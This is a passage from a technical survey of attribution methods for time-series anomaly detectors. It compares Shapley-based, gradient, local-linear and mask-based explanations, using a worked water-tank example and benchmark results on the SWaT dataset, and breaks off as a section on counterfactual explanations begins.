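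For a linear forecaster, a single pair of orderings, one the reverse of the other, gives the exact answer. This is because each term in the squared error involves at most two cells, and each of those two comes first in exactly one of the orderings. In the tank example, if the players arrive in the order level, inflow, observed value, the level adds 16. In the reverse order it adds 36 − 100 = −64, and the average is −24. For nonlinear forecasters, some sampling error remains. With 32 pairs, it was below 5% for five of the six recurrent and transformer forecasters that Zhao and colleagues tested, but 36% for a transformer trained on exchange rates. Their largest windows had 336 cells.

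The fine resolution is useful when timing matters. In one artificial series, the target depended on one channel only around step 9.5 of the window and on another only around step 17.5. TempShap centred the two channels' contributions on steps 9.7 and 17.0, respectively. Using whole channels as players would have lost this timing information.

Choosing larger players also changes the totals, so a channel's Shapley value is not in general the sum of the values of its cells. Zhao and colleagues built a series with two nearly identical channels that both carried the signal. Removing either one had a limited effect because the other still supplied the signal, so a method that removes one cell at a time credited the pair with about 50% of its joint value. TempShap credited it with 104%. An exact Shapley calculation with whole channels as players gave 347% and split this unevenly between the two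 copies. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the different coalitions and to the very unrealistic input produced by deleting one copy's whole history while keeping the other.

TimeSHAP, published in 2021 for recurrent classifiers, avoids treating every cell as a separate player. Zhao and colleagues describe it as running KernelSHAP over time steps, over channels and over cells. Le Nguyen and Ifrim write in *TSHAP* that it also prunes the distant past, on the assumption that recent readings matter more, and finds important events by intersecting the important channels with the important time steps. For the water-plant window, one calculation has 50 players and another has 51. However, if one channel matters only at step 10 and another only at step 40, the intersection has four cells, two of them irrelevant. The pruning is also a poor fit for slow drifts, where the oldest readings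 may show when the trouble began.

Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó (2025), in *ShaTS*, form the groups before computing anything. A player can be all readings at one time step, all readings of one channel, or all readings of one stage of the plant. With $K$ background windows $b_k$, the value of a coalition is the average output when the absent groups come from each background window in turn:

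$$v(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\big(x_S,\; b_{k,\,N\setminus S}\big)$$

ShaTS was tested on SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a dataset recorded at a small working water-treatment plant during deliberate attacks. The detector was a recurrent network trained on labelled attacks. It made no forecast, so the attributions divided up its predicted probability of attack. Each window held 10 time steps of 69 inputs, which came from 44 active sensors and actuators. ShaTS treated these 44 as the players and had a sampling budget of 880 coalitions. For comparison, KernelSHAP was run on all 690 values in a window with 3,428 coalitions, and its results were summed for each sensor.

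ShaTS ranked the attacked component first in 14 of the 21 detected attacks, and KernelSHAP did so in 6. ShaTS ranked the attacked stage of the plant first in 19, and KernelSHAP in 8. In one attack on a chemical sensor, ShaTS gave that sensor 91.7% of the total attribution and KernelSHAP gave it 17.8%. These results measure root-cause accuracy, and grouping may not be the reason ShaTS did better. KernelSHAP had about five sampled coalitions for each coefficient, so noise alone could scatter its attributions over many sensors. Running KernelSHAP on the same 44 groups would have separated the effect of grouping from that of sampling noise, but Franco de la Peña and colleagues did not try this.

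One can check the time-step result more directly. Nine attacks began or ended within the test data. As the window slid past the end of an attack, importance moved towards the oldest readings, and in the last window that raised an alarm, only the oldest time step contributed significantly. This pattern was less clear with KernelSHAP.

TASHAP, part of a drone telemetry system by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TGTV*, divides the window into six continuous time segments. With these segments as the players, there are 64 coalitions, few enough to evaluate them all. With two background windows, this takes 128 model runs and leaves no sampling error, but the values depend heavily on which two background windows are chosen. Each window lasts four seconds, so a segment covers about two thirds of a second across all 48 inputs. Its value can show when the evidence appeared but not in which channel.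 The system also lists the top five sensors, but the published algorithm returns only segment values.

Wang and colleagues pass the attributions to a language model, which writes a fault report. Three raters with a background in drone faults gave the reports 4.67 out of 5 for how well the evidence supported them. That rating applies to the text and is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness. Wang and colleagues did not separately test whether the segments TASHAP picked out had driven the detector's score.

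Le Nguyen and Ifrim reduce the number of players to two: a window of the series and everything outside it. Their method, TSHAP, slides the window along the series and computes the exact Shapley value at each position from four model outputs. Because neighbouring windows overlap, TSHAP tends to spread importance to nearby irrelevant time steps.

The table compares the costs for a window of 50 time steps and 51 channels, using each method's published settings.

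| Method | Players | Cost for one window |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 2,550 cells | 7,148 coalitions, times the number of background windows |
| TempShap | 2,550 cells | 2,551 runs per ordering, 163,264 at the default setting |
| TimeSHAP | 50 time steps, then 51 channels | Two much smaller KernelSHAP problems, plus selected cells |
| ShaTS | 51 channels | Budget of 1,020 coalitions, times 500 background windows |
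| TASHAP | 6 segments | 64 coalitions, times 2 background windows |

### Replacement values that minimise the anomaly score

Takeishi and Kawahara object to fixed replacement values because a good reference depends on the record in question and on which of its readings are present. Their value function lets the absent readings take whichever nearby values make the anomaly score $e$ as low as possible:

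$$v(S) = \min_{y \text{ near } x,\;\; y_S = x_S} e(y)$$

The result is the part of the score that the readings in $S$ make unavoidable. In the tank, freeing any one of the three values can reduce the error to zero, with a level of 17.5, an inflow of 16 or an observed value of 10. If the search allows these values, $v$ is 0 for seven of the eight coalitions and 36 for the full one, and each player receives 12. The even split makes sense because one equation isn't enough to identify which of its three terms is wrong. In a plant with many related channels, a faulty reading may conflict with several healthy ones. Freeing the faulty reading then lowers the score far more than freeing a healthy one, so the faulty reading receives a larger share.

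Solving a separate minimisation for every coalition would be far too slow. Takeishi and Kawahara instead solve one problem with all readings free and one for each reading held at its real value, penalising large departures from the original record in every case. They average these solutions for larger coalitions, then estimate the Shapley values by least squares, as in KernelSHAP. For 2,550 readings, this takes 2,551 minimisations. They describe the method as quick for 100 to 500 inputs and leave larger problems open. The method also needs the gradient of the anomaly score, and estimating it for a detector that returns only scores would take many extra queries.

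They tested the method on six tables of static data, and none of the detectors was a forecaster. In each test, they shifted one feature of a normal record by one to two standard deviations, or flipped it if it was binary. They then measured the mean reciprocal rank of the altered feature, which is 1 if that feature always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The method beat the other Shapley variants in most settings. It scored 0.95 for one detector on a musk-molecule dataset with 166 features, where KernelSHAP scored 0.25, but only 0.04 for another detector on heart-rhythm data with 274 features.

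### Marginal and conditional replacement

Most of the methods above use marginal replacement. They replace an absent reading with a value drawn from its channel's normal operation, or with the average of such values, regardless of the other channels' readings. Conditional replacement draws from the values the channel normally takes given the remaining readings.

Suppose the tank's level averages 5 overall but 9 when the inflow is 4. With marginal replacement, the level reading of 10 contributes 4 to the forecast, as before. With conditional replacement, it contributes 0.8 × (10 − 9) = 0.8, because 10 is only slightly above the average level at that inflow. Marginal replacement also gives the forecaster a level of 5 together with an inflow of 4, a combination that may never have occurred in its training data.

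Takeishi and Kawahara point out that Shapley values based on conditional replacement lose the dummy property, because they depend on the data as well as on the model. If outdoor temperature rises and falls with the level, knowing the temperature changes the expected level and therefore the expected forecast. The temperature then gets a share of the attribution even if the forecaster ignores it. Zhao and colleagues repeat the common summary that marginal values are "true to the model" and conditional values are "true to the data". Which of them describes a forecaster more faithfully depends on how the forecaster behaves on unrealistic inputs, which a later section discusses.

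Takeishi and Kawahara consider it unrealistic to estimate a conditional distribution in the presence of an anomaly, because anomalies usually lie outside the normal data. For example, when a stuck meter's reading is inconsistent with every other channel, the normal data may not show how the other channels behave at that reading.

### Attribution from similar normal windows

Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, put conditional replacement into practice by looking up similar moments in the plant's normal history. To explain the score $f(W)$ of an anomalous window $W$, their method takes four steps for each channel $j$:

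1. Compress the normal windows into a few numbers each, either 8 numbers from a variational autoencoder (a probabilistic kind of autoencoder) or 10 from UMAP, a technique for mapping data into fewer dimensions.
2. Leave out channel $j$ and find the three normal windows that most resemble the anomalous one in the remaining channels.
3. Replace the whole course of channel $j$ in the anomalous window with its course in each of the three.
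4. Average the resulting drop in the anomaly score.

With $W_{-j}$ for the other channels and $W'_j$ for a replacement, the attribution is

$$\hat\phi_j = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{W'} \big[f(W) - f(W_{-j},\, W'_j)\big]$$

Replacing one channel at a time computes only one term of the Shapley sum, the one in which the channel leaves the full coalition, so the result is not a Shapley value. In the tank example, with the observed value fixed at 16, replacing only the level raises the error from 36 to 100, and replacing only the inflow raises it to 49. The one-at-a-time contributions are therefore −64 and −13, which add up to −77. The joint contribution, found by replacing both channels, is −85, which equals the sum of the Shapley values, −68 and −17. A channel that the detector ignores still always gets zero under the one-at-a-time method, because replacing it changes nothing, whereas conditional Shapley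 values can give such a channel a nonzero contribution.

Mishra and colleagues also prove a bound on how far conditional and marginal attribution can differ when each replaces one channel:

$$\big|\phi_j^{\text{cond}} - \phi_j^{\text{marg}}\big| \;\le\; L \cdot W_1\big(p(W_j \mid W_{-j}),\; p(W_j)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the fastest rate at which the score can change as channel $j$ changes, and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The bound holds because both attributions contain the real score $f(W)$, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other and leaves the difference between two averages of the same function. Since the function never changes faster than $L$, these averages can't differ by more than $L$ times the distance between the distributions. For the tank's forecast, $L$ is 0.8. If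 the conditional distribution of the level is the marginal one shifted from 5 to 9, the distance is 4 and the bound is 3.2, which is exactly the gap between the two attributions, 4 and 0.8.

The bound shows that the choice matters little for a channel nearly independent of the others. It does not show which attribution is right, although Mishra and colleagues call the gap a bias of the marginal version. For a squared error, no single $L$ holds everywhere, because the slope grows with the error. The bound is therefore loosest for the large errors that set off alarms.

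The main experiment used all 51 SWaT channels and windows of 50 time steps. The detector was a variational autoencoder, which reconstructs the window rather than forecasting. The score was the share of attacked channels ranked in the top 3, 5 or 10. For comparison, the last row gives the average shares for a random ranking, which are 3/51, 5/51 and 10/51.

| Method | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
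| Conditional, autoencoder retrieval | 0.537 | 0.601 | 0.694 |
| Conditional, UMAP retrieval | 0.481 | 0.523 | 0.638 |
| ShaTS | 0.393 | 0.513 | 0.601 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.055 | 0.064 | 0.138 |
| Random ranking | 0.059 | 0.098 | 0.196 |

KernelSHAP did no better than chance. On a second dataset, from a distributed computing system with 10 channels, its top 3 contained 0.311 of the true causes, compared with 0.300 by chance. Something had gone wrong with the estimate, possibly in the sampling, so a tenfold improvement over KernelSHAP is not evidence for conditional replacement. ShaTS is a more useful comparison. It scored 0.915 on the second dataset, close to the 0.948 and 0.956 of the two conditional versions.

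The lead over ShaTS on SWaT equals about five attacks. The score of 0.537 is an average over 36 attacks. The top three channels included every attacked channel in 17 of them, some in 5 and none in 14. At least twelve attacks manipulated several channels, and the method ranked all the manipulated channels in its top three for only one of these attacks. Replacing one channel at a time would produce this weakness, because the anomaly score can stay high as long as another manipulated channel remains. But attacks on several channels may also be harder to trace.

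The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of conditional replacement, because ShaTS differs in averaging over coalitions and sampling them as well as in its replacement values. Isolating the effect would require running the same one-at-a-time method with randomly chosen normal windows. Mishra and colleagues did this, but they show only heat maps of one example, in which random windows gave more diffuse attributions with several false positives. Their other checks suggest that close similarity isn't critical. Using the 50 most similar windows instead of 3 changed the top-3 score from 0.537 to 0.550. Window length mattered more, with a score of 0.592 for 5 time steps and 0.287 for 500.

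All these scores measure root-cause accuracy. Mishra and colleagues aim for explanations that are "faithful to the anomaly detector", but they compare each ranking only with the list of attacked channels, not with the detector's behaviour. They repeated the experiment with four other detectors and got top-3 scores between 0.425 and 0.564, always above ShaTS. They interpret this as robustness, but a method whose rankings depended little on the detector could produce equally stable scores. In a trial on a blast furnace with over 100 sensors, process engineers used their knowledge of the plant to assess the plausibility of the explanations, and judged that the method had identified the right groups of sensors in nearly all the anomalies they evaluated.

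The method isn't fast either. Three replacements for each of 51 channels need only 153 changed windows, but explaining one SWaT window took about 22 seconds. ShaTS took as long, and KernelSHAP took 18.7 seconds. Franco de la Peña and colleagues had found ShaTS faster than KernelSHAP and mostly able to keep up with one reading a second, but they used windows of 10 time steps and a different computer. Another version of the method replaces single readings to show when the anomaly began, and it needs 7,650 changed windows. Mishra and colleagues add up this version's results to get a total for each channel. Because squared error is not additive, this total can differ from the effect of replacing the whole channel at once.

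### How background data change the answer

Many users fill absent readings with zeros, as if zero meant "no information". Le Nguyen and Ifrim trained classifiers on 49 two-class time-series datasets and gave each classifier an all-zero series. In 42 cases, the classifier assigned the series to one class with over 95% confidence. For a detector whose channels have been rescaled to zero mean, a window of zeros likewise describes a plant in which every channel stays constant at its average, which may never have happened.

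The researchers also measured how the background affects the attributions, using a classifier simple enough that the correct attributions are known. It receives a series with two bursts of sine waves, counts the cycles in each, and returns "positive" if the two frequencies add up to more than 60. The correct attribution is the frequency minus 30 (half the threshold) for each burst, and zero for everything else. The researchers compared TSHAP's attributions with the correct ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 for attributions in perfect proportion and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was −0.174 with a background of zeros, 0.708 with the average of the training series, 0.906 with the training series themselves, and 0.911 with an artificial series close to the classifier's decision boundary.

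Unlike the SWaT scores, this test compares an explanation with what the model computes, so it is evidence about faithfulness. However, the reference answer favours a background near 60, because it subtracts half the threshold from each burst and so explains why the sum is above or below 60. In a second experiment, where the model returned the sum of the frequencies and the correct attribution measured that sum from zero, a background of zeros reached 0.922. Le Nguyen and Ifrim therefore recommend background data on which the model's average output equals the value one wants to compare with.

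For a detector, a background of normal windows would explain why the score is higher than usual, and a background of windows with scores near the threshold would explain why it was high enough for an alarm. The SWaT test of ShaTS used neither kind of background, since 12.1% of its 500 background windows contained attacks. If the classifier returns 1 for attacks and 0 otherwise, its average output on this background is about 0.12, and the attributions for an alarm with output 1 add up to about 0.88. A channel that is under attack in many background windows may also get too little credit, because the method sometimes replaces its faulty reading with another faulty one.

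Choosing background data similar to the anomaly can improve or worsen KernelSHAP's attributions. Takeishi and Kawahara compared a background of eight cluster centres from the training data with one of the eight training records most similar to the anomaly. With the same detector, switching from the cluster centres to the similar records raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.25 to 0.84 on the musk data but lowered it from 0.78 to 0.09 on a dataset of yes-or-no features from lymph-node examinations.

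Zhao and colleagues report more reassuring results for TempShap. Replacing the training mean with random normal values moved the average time step of the attributions by at most 1.4 steps in a window of 24, and conditional replacement moved it by about one step or less in eight of nine cases. But most of their attributions were spread almost evenly over the window, so the average would stay near the middle even if the attributions of individual cells changed.

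A more sensitive test by Zhao and colleagues gave a different result. They deleted cells in order of attribution and measured how quickly the forecasts got worse. When they replaced the deleted cells with the training mean, TempShap's order worsened the forecasts more in 24 of 27 runs than the order from PAX-TS, a simpler method that perturbs small parts of the window. When they instead filled the cells with values predicted from the remaining readings, TempShap's order worsened the forecasts more in only 3 runs.

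## Gradients, local linear fits and learned masks

Shapley estimates are slow because they rerun the forecaster each time they switch readings on or off. Gradient methods differentiate the forecaster, which gives a slope for every reading in the window at once. Local linear methods fit a linear function to the forecaster's outputs for inputs close to the window. Mask methods search for a subset of readings that is enough to reproduce the output.

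### Saliency maps

A saliency map is the gradient of a model's output with respect to its input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) proposed it for image classifiers, where one back-propagation pass (the backward calculation also used in training) computes a value for every pixel. For a detector, Fung and colleagues replace the class score with the mean squared error over all channels and back-propagate that error to the readings in the window. The method needs no baseline but requires access to the forecaster's internals. Saliency maps are useless for boosted trees, whose output changes in steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

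Fung and colleagues then multiply each slope by the reading itself:

$$A(W) = W \times \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{MSE}(W)}{\partial W}$$

In the tank with the gauge at 16, multiplying each slope by its input turns the slopes of −9.6 for the level and −6 for the inflow into −96 and −24. The multiplication implicitly uses zero as a baseline. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that an input of zero then always scores zero, so if a classifier encodes black as zero, the explanation can't highlight a black ball. In a detector whose channels have zero mean, a sensor stuck at its average would score zero at every time step, however strongly the forecast depends on it.

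A gradient also covers only very small changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, although the input is the only reason the output is 1. A tank that overflows at 12 behaves the same way, if the forecaster has learned the limit:

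$$\text{next level} = \min(12,\; 0.8 \times \text{current level} + 0.5 \times \text{inflow})$$

With a level of 10 and an inflow of 16, the forecast is 12 and both slopes are zero, so the map is blank. This is correct for small changes, but it doesn't explain why the forecast is 12.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy for this saturation is to add up the slopes on the way from a baseline to the input. For an output $F$, a window $w$ and a baseline $w'$, the integrated gradient of reading $i$ is

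$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (w_i - w'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(w' + \alpha (w - w')\big)}{\partial w_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice, one averages the gradient at equally spaced points on the straight line between the baseline and the input. Sundararajan and colleagues use 20 to 300 points. Fung and colleagues use 200, with each channel's average in normal operation as the baseline.

In the overflowing tank, with baselines of 5 and 2, the forecast climbs from 5 to 12 over the first 7/11 of the straight line and is flat after that. Integrated gradients therefore attribute 5 × 0.8 × 7/11 ≈ 2.5 to the level and 14 × 0.5 × 7/11 ≈ 4.5 to the inflow. These add up to 7, the full rise in the forecast, because integrated gradients always satisfy this property, called completeness. Shapley values for the same forecast also add up to 7, but they are 2 for the level and 5 for the inflow, because they are computed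 by moving one reading at a time from its baseline to its real value, while the straight line moves both together. For the squared error of the original tank, both methods give exactly −68 and −17.

The choice of path therefore affects the attribution. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that any other path from baseline to input preserves the method's formal guarantees, except possibly equal treatment of interchangeable inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a case where their result differs from the Shapley one, and they call preferring theirs somewhat subjective.

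Completeness also holds when the path runs through impossible states. *TIMING* (2025) argues that, with a baseline of zero, every point on the path is a scaled-down copy of the original series, and that the model may not have been trained on such inputs. For example, the path would include a half-on state for a pump that is only ever off or on. *TIMING* masks whole segments of the series and leaves others intact, so that each gradient calculation retains some realistic stretches. Expected gradients, another variant that Fung and colleagues tested, average over many baselines drawn from normal operation but still use straight-line paths.

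### SmoothGrad and a benchmark with planted changes

Smilkov and colleagues found that the slopes of an image classifier can fluctuate sharply between two images that look identical. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat{M}(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F(w + \varepsilon_j)}{\partial w}, \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

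In the SmoothGrad paper, Smilkov et al. recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the input range and report little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies of the input. Their evidence was mainly visual. In a random sample of 200 images, they judged the smoothed maps more coherent than plain gradients or integrated gradients, which is evidence of plausibility.

SmoothGrad gives the gradient of a blurred version of the model. For a linear forecaster and its squared error, this equals the plain gradient because the effects of the noise average out. For other forecasters, the result depends on $\sigma$. Noise of 10% of a sensor's range may also be far larger than any change a well-controlled plant shows from one second to the next.

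Fung and colleagues compared these methods on artificial cases. They took a normal window, used the model's forecast as the observed value so that the error was zero, and shifted one channel in the window by two standard deviations, making it the only source of error. For a convolutional network trained on SWaT, the saliency map gave that channel an average rank of 2.6, compared with 16.4 for a ranking by channel error. SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and expected gradients did not beat the plain map for any of the nine combinations of network type and dataset. Fung and colleagues suggest that random noise suits images better than precise plant dynamics, and that no single reference window represents normal operation well.

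Multiplying the gradient by the reading probably helped the saliency map here. In the tank, the error's slopes are in the ratio 8 to 5 whichever reading someone changes, so a plain gradient would always rank the level first. If the readings are in standard deviations from the mean, shifting a channel by two deviations gives it a large multiplier.

### Why recurrent forecasters lose the early readings

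A recurrent network reads the window one step at a time and updates a hidden state $h$. The slope for an early reading $x_t$ has to pass back through every later update:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_T}\; J_T\, J_{T-1} \cdots J_{t+1}\; \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

Here $J_i$ is the slope of the hidden state at step $i$ with respect to the state one step earlier. If each of the 49 factors between the first and last step of a 50-step window were 0.9, their product would be below 0.006. The LSTM, a common recurrent network, has a forget gate that controls how much of its memory passes to the next step. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) showed that this gate does not preserve enough of the slope either.

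They trained LSTM classifiers on noise with a signal added in the first 30, the middle 40 or the last 30 of 100 time steps. With the signal in the middle, the classifier was 98.6% accurate, so it must have used those steps, yet the overlap between the saliency map and the data was 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. With an early signal the overlap was also 0.000, but accuracy was only 53.4%, barely above chance. The model had hardly learned to use the early steps, so a map that left them out may have been faithful. The overlap measure depends on the size of the slopes as well as their position, so a value of zero does not prove that the map ranked the wrong steps first. Fading saliency and real forgetting thus produce similar maps. If a map of a recurrent forecaster highlights only the newest readings, an engineer can't tell from it which of the two has occurred.

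The available fixes change the model, so they don't explain a detector that is already running. Ismail and colleagues gave each step of the LSTM direct access to earlier inputs, which raised the overlap to between 0.10 and 0.12. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) removed the bias towards late steps with a different training procedure.

Gradient-based explanations also have trouble identifying which channels are important. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, generated 70 datasets with known signals and tested classifiers that were over 95% accurate. The saliency maps often highlighted the right time step but marked nearly every channel in it as important. For LSTMs, hiding the inputs that a map ranked highest reduced accuracy about as much as hiding inputs at random. The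 network type affected the quality of the maps more than the explanation method did.

Their proposed fix, temporal saliency rescaling, can be applied to any such method. It masks each time step in turn and measures how much the whole map changes. It then does the same for each channel within the steps that passed a threshold, and multiplies the two scores. This improved the maps substantially, but a window of 50 steps and 51 channels can require up to 2,601 maps instead of one.

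### LIME and LEMNA

LIME and LEMNA need only the ability to query the forecaster. LIME works as follows:

1. Generate many altered copies $w_m$ of the window by changing its readings at random.
2. Run the forecaster on each copy and record the output $F(w_m)$.
3. Give each copy a weight $\pi_m$ that shrinks with its distance from the original window.
4. Find the linear formula that best fits the weighted outputs.
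5. Use its coefficients $b$ as the attributions.

Step 4 minimises

$$\sum_m \pi_m \big[F(w_m) - b_0 - b \cdot w_m\big]^2$$

LEMNA replaces the single line with a mixture of several, so different lines can cover different sides of a bend. It also uses a fused lasso, which penalises differences between neighbouring coefficients. This suits time series if neighbours are successive readings of one sensor, but if the software flattens the window so that neighbours are different sensors at the same moment, the penalty smooths across unrelated channels. In the artificial cases described above, LEMNA and SHAP beat LIME. Fung and colleagues attribute this to LIME's linear approximation, but that can't be the whole reason, since KernelSHAP also fits a linear function.

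Fung and colleagues list both methods as needing no baseline, but the random copies serve a similar purpose. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) treat the choice of local neighbourhood as part of a method's definition, which studies should report.

The original tank shows how much the width of the sampling range can matter. With the gauge at 16, the alarm sounds as long as the forecast is below 13. A linear fit can explain the alarm itself, coded as 1 or 0, by varying only the level reading evenly around 10. Within 3 units either way, every copy triggers the alarm, so the fit is perfect and its coefficient is zero. Within 4 units the coefficient is −0.023, and within 7 units it is −0.076. The 3-unit fit is the least informative even though it is perfect, and no width is the correct one.

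Explaining the forecast avoids the jump, but the forecast's slope can still change abruptly. In the overflowing tank, a level of 10 and an inflow of 8 put the forecast exactly at the limit of 12. The slope for the level is 0.8 below this point and zero above it. A line fitted to evenly spread copies has a slope of 0.4, which is wrong on both sides, yet it accounts for 80% of the variation in the forecasts. Narrowing the neighbourhood changes neither figure. A high goodness of fit is therefore weak evidence that the fitted slope is right when an alarm is raised near an overflow limit, a valve switch or any other point where the forecaster's behaviour changes abruptly.

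Random sampling can also change the explanation. Determining 2,550 coefficients and an intercept from the data alone requires at least 2,551 copies. If the forecaster is linear, any sufficiently large and varied sample then gives the same formula. If it is nonlinear, the formula depends on which copies are drawn, so two runs can rank the readings differently. Fixing the random seed makes the ranking repeatable but no more accurate.

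### Dynamask, FIT and WinIT

Dynamask learns a mask $m$ with a value between 0 and 1 for every reading. Values near 1 keep the reading and values near 0 replace it, usually with a moving average of the same channel, $\tilde{w}$. For a forecaster with a single output, the calculation can take this form:

$$\min_m\; \big[F(w) - F(m \odot w + (1-m) \odot \tilde{w})\big]^2 + \lambda \cdot \text{area}(m)$$

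The symbol $\odot$ denotes elementwise multiplication, and the second term favors masks that keep few readings. The optimized mask selects a small set of readings that nearly reproduces the output, but this set may omit some readings the forecaster uses. For example, if two gauges measure the same level and either is enough for the forecast, the mask can drop one of them without changing the forecast.

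The moving average keeps the altered window smooth, but it makes the explanation omit stuck sensors, one of the most common faults. A stuck sensor's moving average equals its reading, so masking the sensor changes nothing and the penalty on area drives its mask to zero.

FIT, by contrast, hides a reading and fills it with a draw from a generator trained to predict missing readings from the others. It then measures how far the model's predicted probabilities move, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. WinIT extends this to effects that appear several steps later, by adding up the changes over a stretch of time. Both suit classifiers, which output probabilities. A forecaster that outputs one number needs an assumed error spread $\sigma$ first. With a bell curve around each forecast, the divergence is

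$$\frac{\big(f(w) - f(w_{\text{hidden}})\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

If the generator fills in an inflow of 2 for the tank, the forecast falls from 10 to 9, and with $\sigma = 1$ the inflow scores 0.5.

These methods can miss readings that affect the forecast. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) tested them on a forecaster that outputs a weighted sum of the last two readings. FIT and WinIT gave the older reading a score of 0.00, Dynamask gave it 0.01, and integrated gradients gave it 0.40. The scales differ, but a score of zero is wrong on any of them because the forecast depends on that reading. One possible cause is that when a generator fills in the hidden reading fairly accurately, the forecast changes little.

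### The information bottleneck and TimeX++

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, give masks a theoretical basis. The aim is to find a part $X'$ of the series $X$ that carries as little information about $X$ as possible while still determining the model's output $Y$:

$$\min_{X'}\; I(X; X') - \alpha\, I(X'; Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is too hard to compute for long series, so their method, TimeX++, trains two neural networks on a substitute. The extractor gives each reading a probability $\pi$ of being kept and draws a mask from these probabilities. The generator receives the series and the mask, and produces a new, complete series. Training rewards a generated series that gets the same label from the classifier, with penalties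 that do the following:

- pull the probabilities towards a preset value $r$ and discourage fragmented masks;
- keep the generated series close to a reference, in which random background values replace the dropped readings;
- keep the generated series similar in distribution to the reference series.

A second mode generates counterfactuals. An earlier version, TimeX, also trained a second predictive model, whereas TimeX++ uses the original classifier. Zheng and colleagues call this classifier a black box, but training the two networks by gradient descent requires passing gradients back through it.

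Once trained, TimeX++ produces an explanation in one forward pass. On a boiler dataset with 20 channels, integrated gradients took about 136 times as long and Dynamask over 4,000 times as long, not counting the 3 to 15 minutes needed to train TimeX++ on each data split. In all five tests with a transformer classifier, TimeX++ had the highest area under the precision-recall curve of seven methods for locating planted patterns or known heartbeat features. With a convolutional classifier, integrated gradients beat TimeX++ on one dataset, 0.991 to 0.913.

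Two details of the design weaken the bottleneck. The penalty for each reading is

$$\pi \log\frac{\pi}{r} + (1-\pi)\log\frac{1-\pi}{1-r}$$

and the default for attributions is $r = 0.5$. At that value, keeping a reading for certain costs exactly as much as dropping it for certain, so the term does not favour small masks. The generator also receives the whole series, including the readings that the mask drops, and could use them to reproduce the label. Only the reference penalty holds it back. Without that penalty, the score on heartbeat recordings fell from 0.660 to 0.152. Removing the penalty on distribution cost much less, with a drop to 0.642.

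Zheng and colleagues check in three ways whether the generated series resemble real data. Kernel density estimation builds a smooth density from the original series and computes how likely the new ones are under it. The KL divergence compares the two distributions directly. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the averages of the two sets after mapping them into a richer space of features. TimeX++ came out best in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was on an artificial dataset called SeqComb-UV:

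| Treatment of dropped readings | Log-density (higher is closer) | KL divergence (lower is closer) | MMD (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | −90.1 | 0.399 | 0.167 |
| Mean | −83.0 | 0.325 | 0.111 |
| Random background | −100.1 | 0.498 | 0.009 |
| TimeX++ generator | −57.9 | 0.060 | 0.078 |

Random background values are the worst choice by two measures and the best by the third, so a study that reported only one measure could rank them either first or last. A generated series can also closely resemble real data even if the mask has left out what the classifier used.

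### From a class score to an anomaly score

Most of these methods came from classification, and they differ in how much access to the forecaster they need.

| Method | Access needed | What it compares the window with | Original use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Gradients | Nothing, or zero if multiplied by the input | Image classifiers |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients | Noisy copies | Image classifiers |
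| Integrated gradients | Gradients | A baseline and the path to it | Deep networks, mainly classifiers |
| LIME, LEMNA | Queries | Randomly altered copies | Models with one output |
| Dynamask | Gradients | A moving average | Time-series predictions |
| FIT, WinIT | Queries and data to train a generator | Likely values given the other readings | Predicted probabilities |
| TimeX++ | Gradients and training data | A generated series | Time-series classifiers |

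The change is simple for the gradient methods, because the squared error is as easy to differentiate as a class score. LIME and LEMNA can use the total error as their single output instead of the worst channel's forecast, which does not reflect the deviation.

If a mask only has to keep the alarm on, the natural equivalent of keeping the same label, the smallest mask can be one that keeps no readings at all. This happens in the tank with the gauge at 16, where the alarm sounds even with both readings at their baselines. Requiring the mask to preserve the score instead of the alarm rules this out. The observed values should probably also be open to masking, since the deviation depends on them.

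TimeX++ has a further difficulty with anomalies. If its generator learns from normal data, it has to produce windows that resemble that data but still get a high anomaly score, and a good detector gives few such windows a high score. The generator must therefore either remove the anomaly or depart from the normal data. Training on recorded faults would ease this conflict where enough of them exist.

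## Counterfactual explanations of an anomaly

A counterfactual explanation of an alarm is an altered copy of the series that would not have triggered the alarm and that differs as little as possible from the original. It changes the values of some readings, unlike an attribution, which assigns each reading a share of the anomaly score. Counterfactuals became popular for explaining classifiers, such as models that accept or reject loan applications, because applicants can use them to see what they could change. An operator can use them to see what the detector would have treated as normal.

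### Several changes silence the same alarm

Let $z$ stand for everything the detector receives, meaning the window and the observed values that follow it, and let $z'$ be the altered copy. With anomaly score $s$ and threshold $\tau$, the search is

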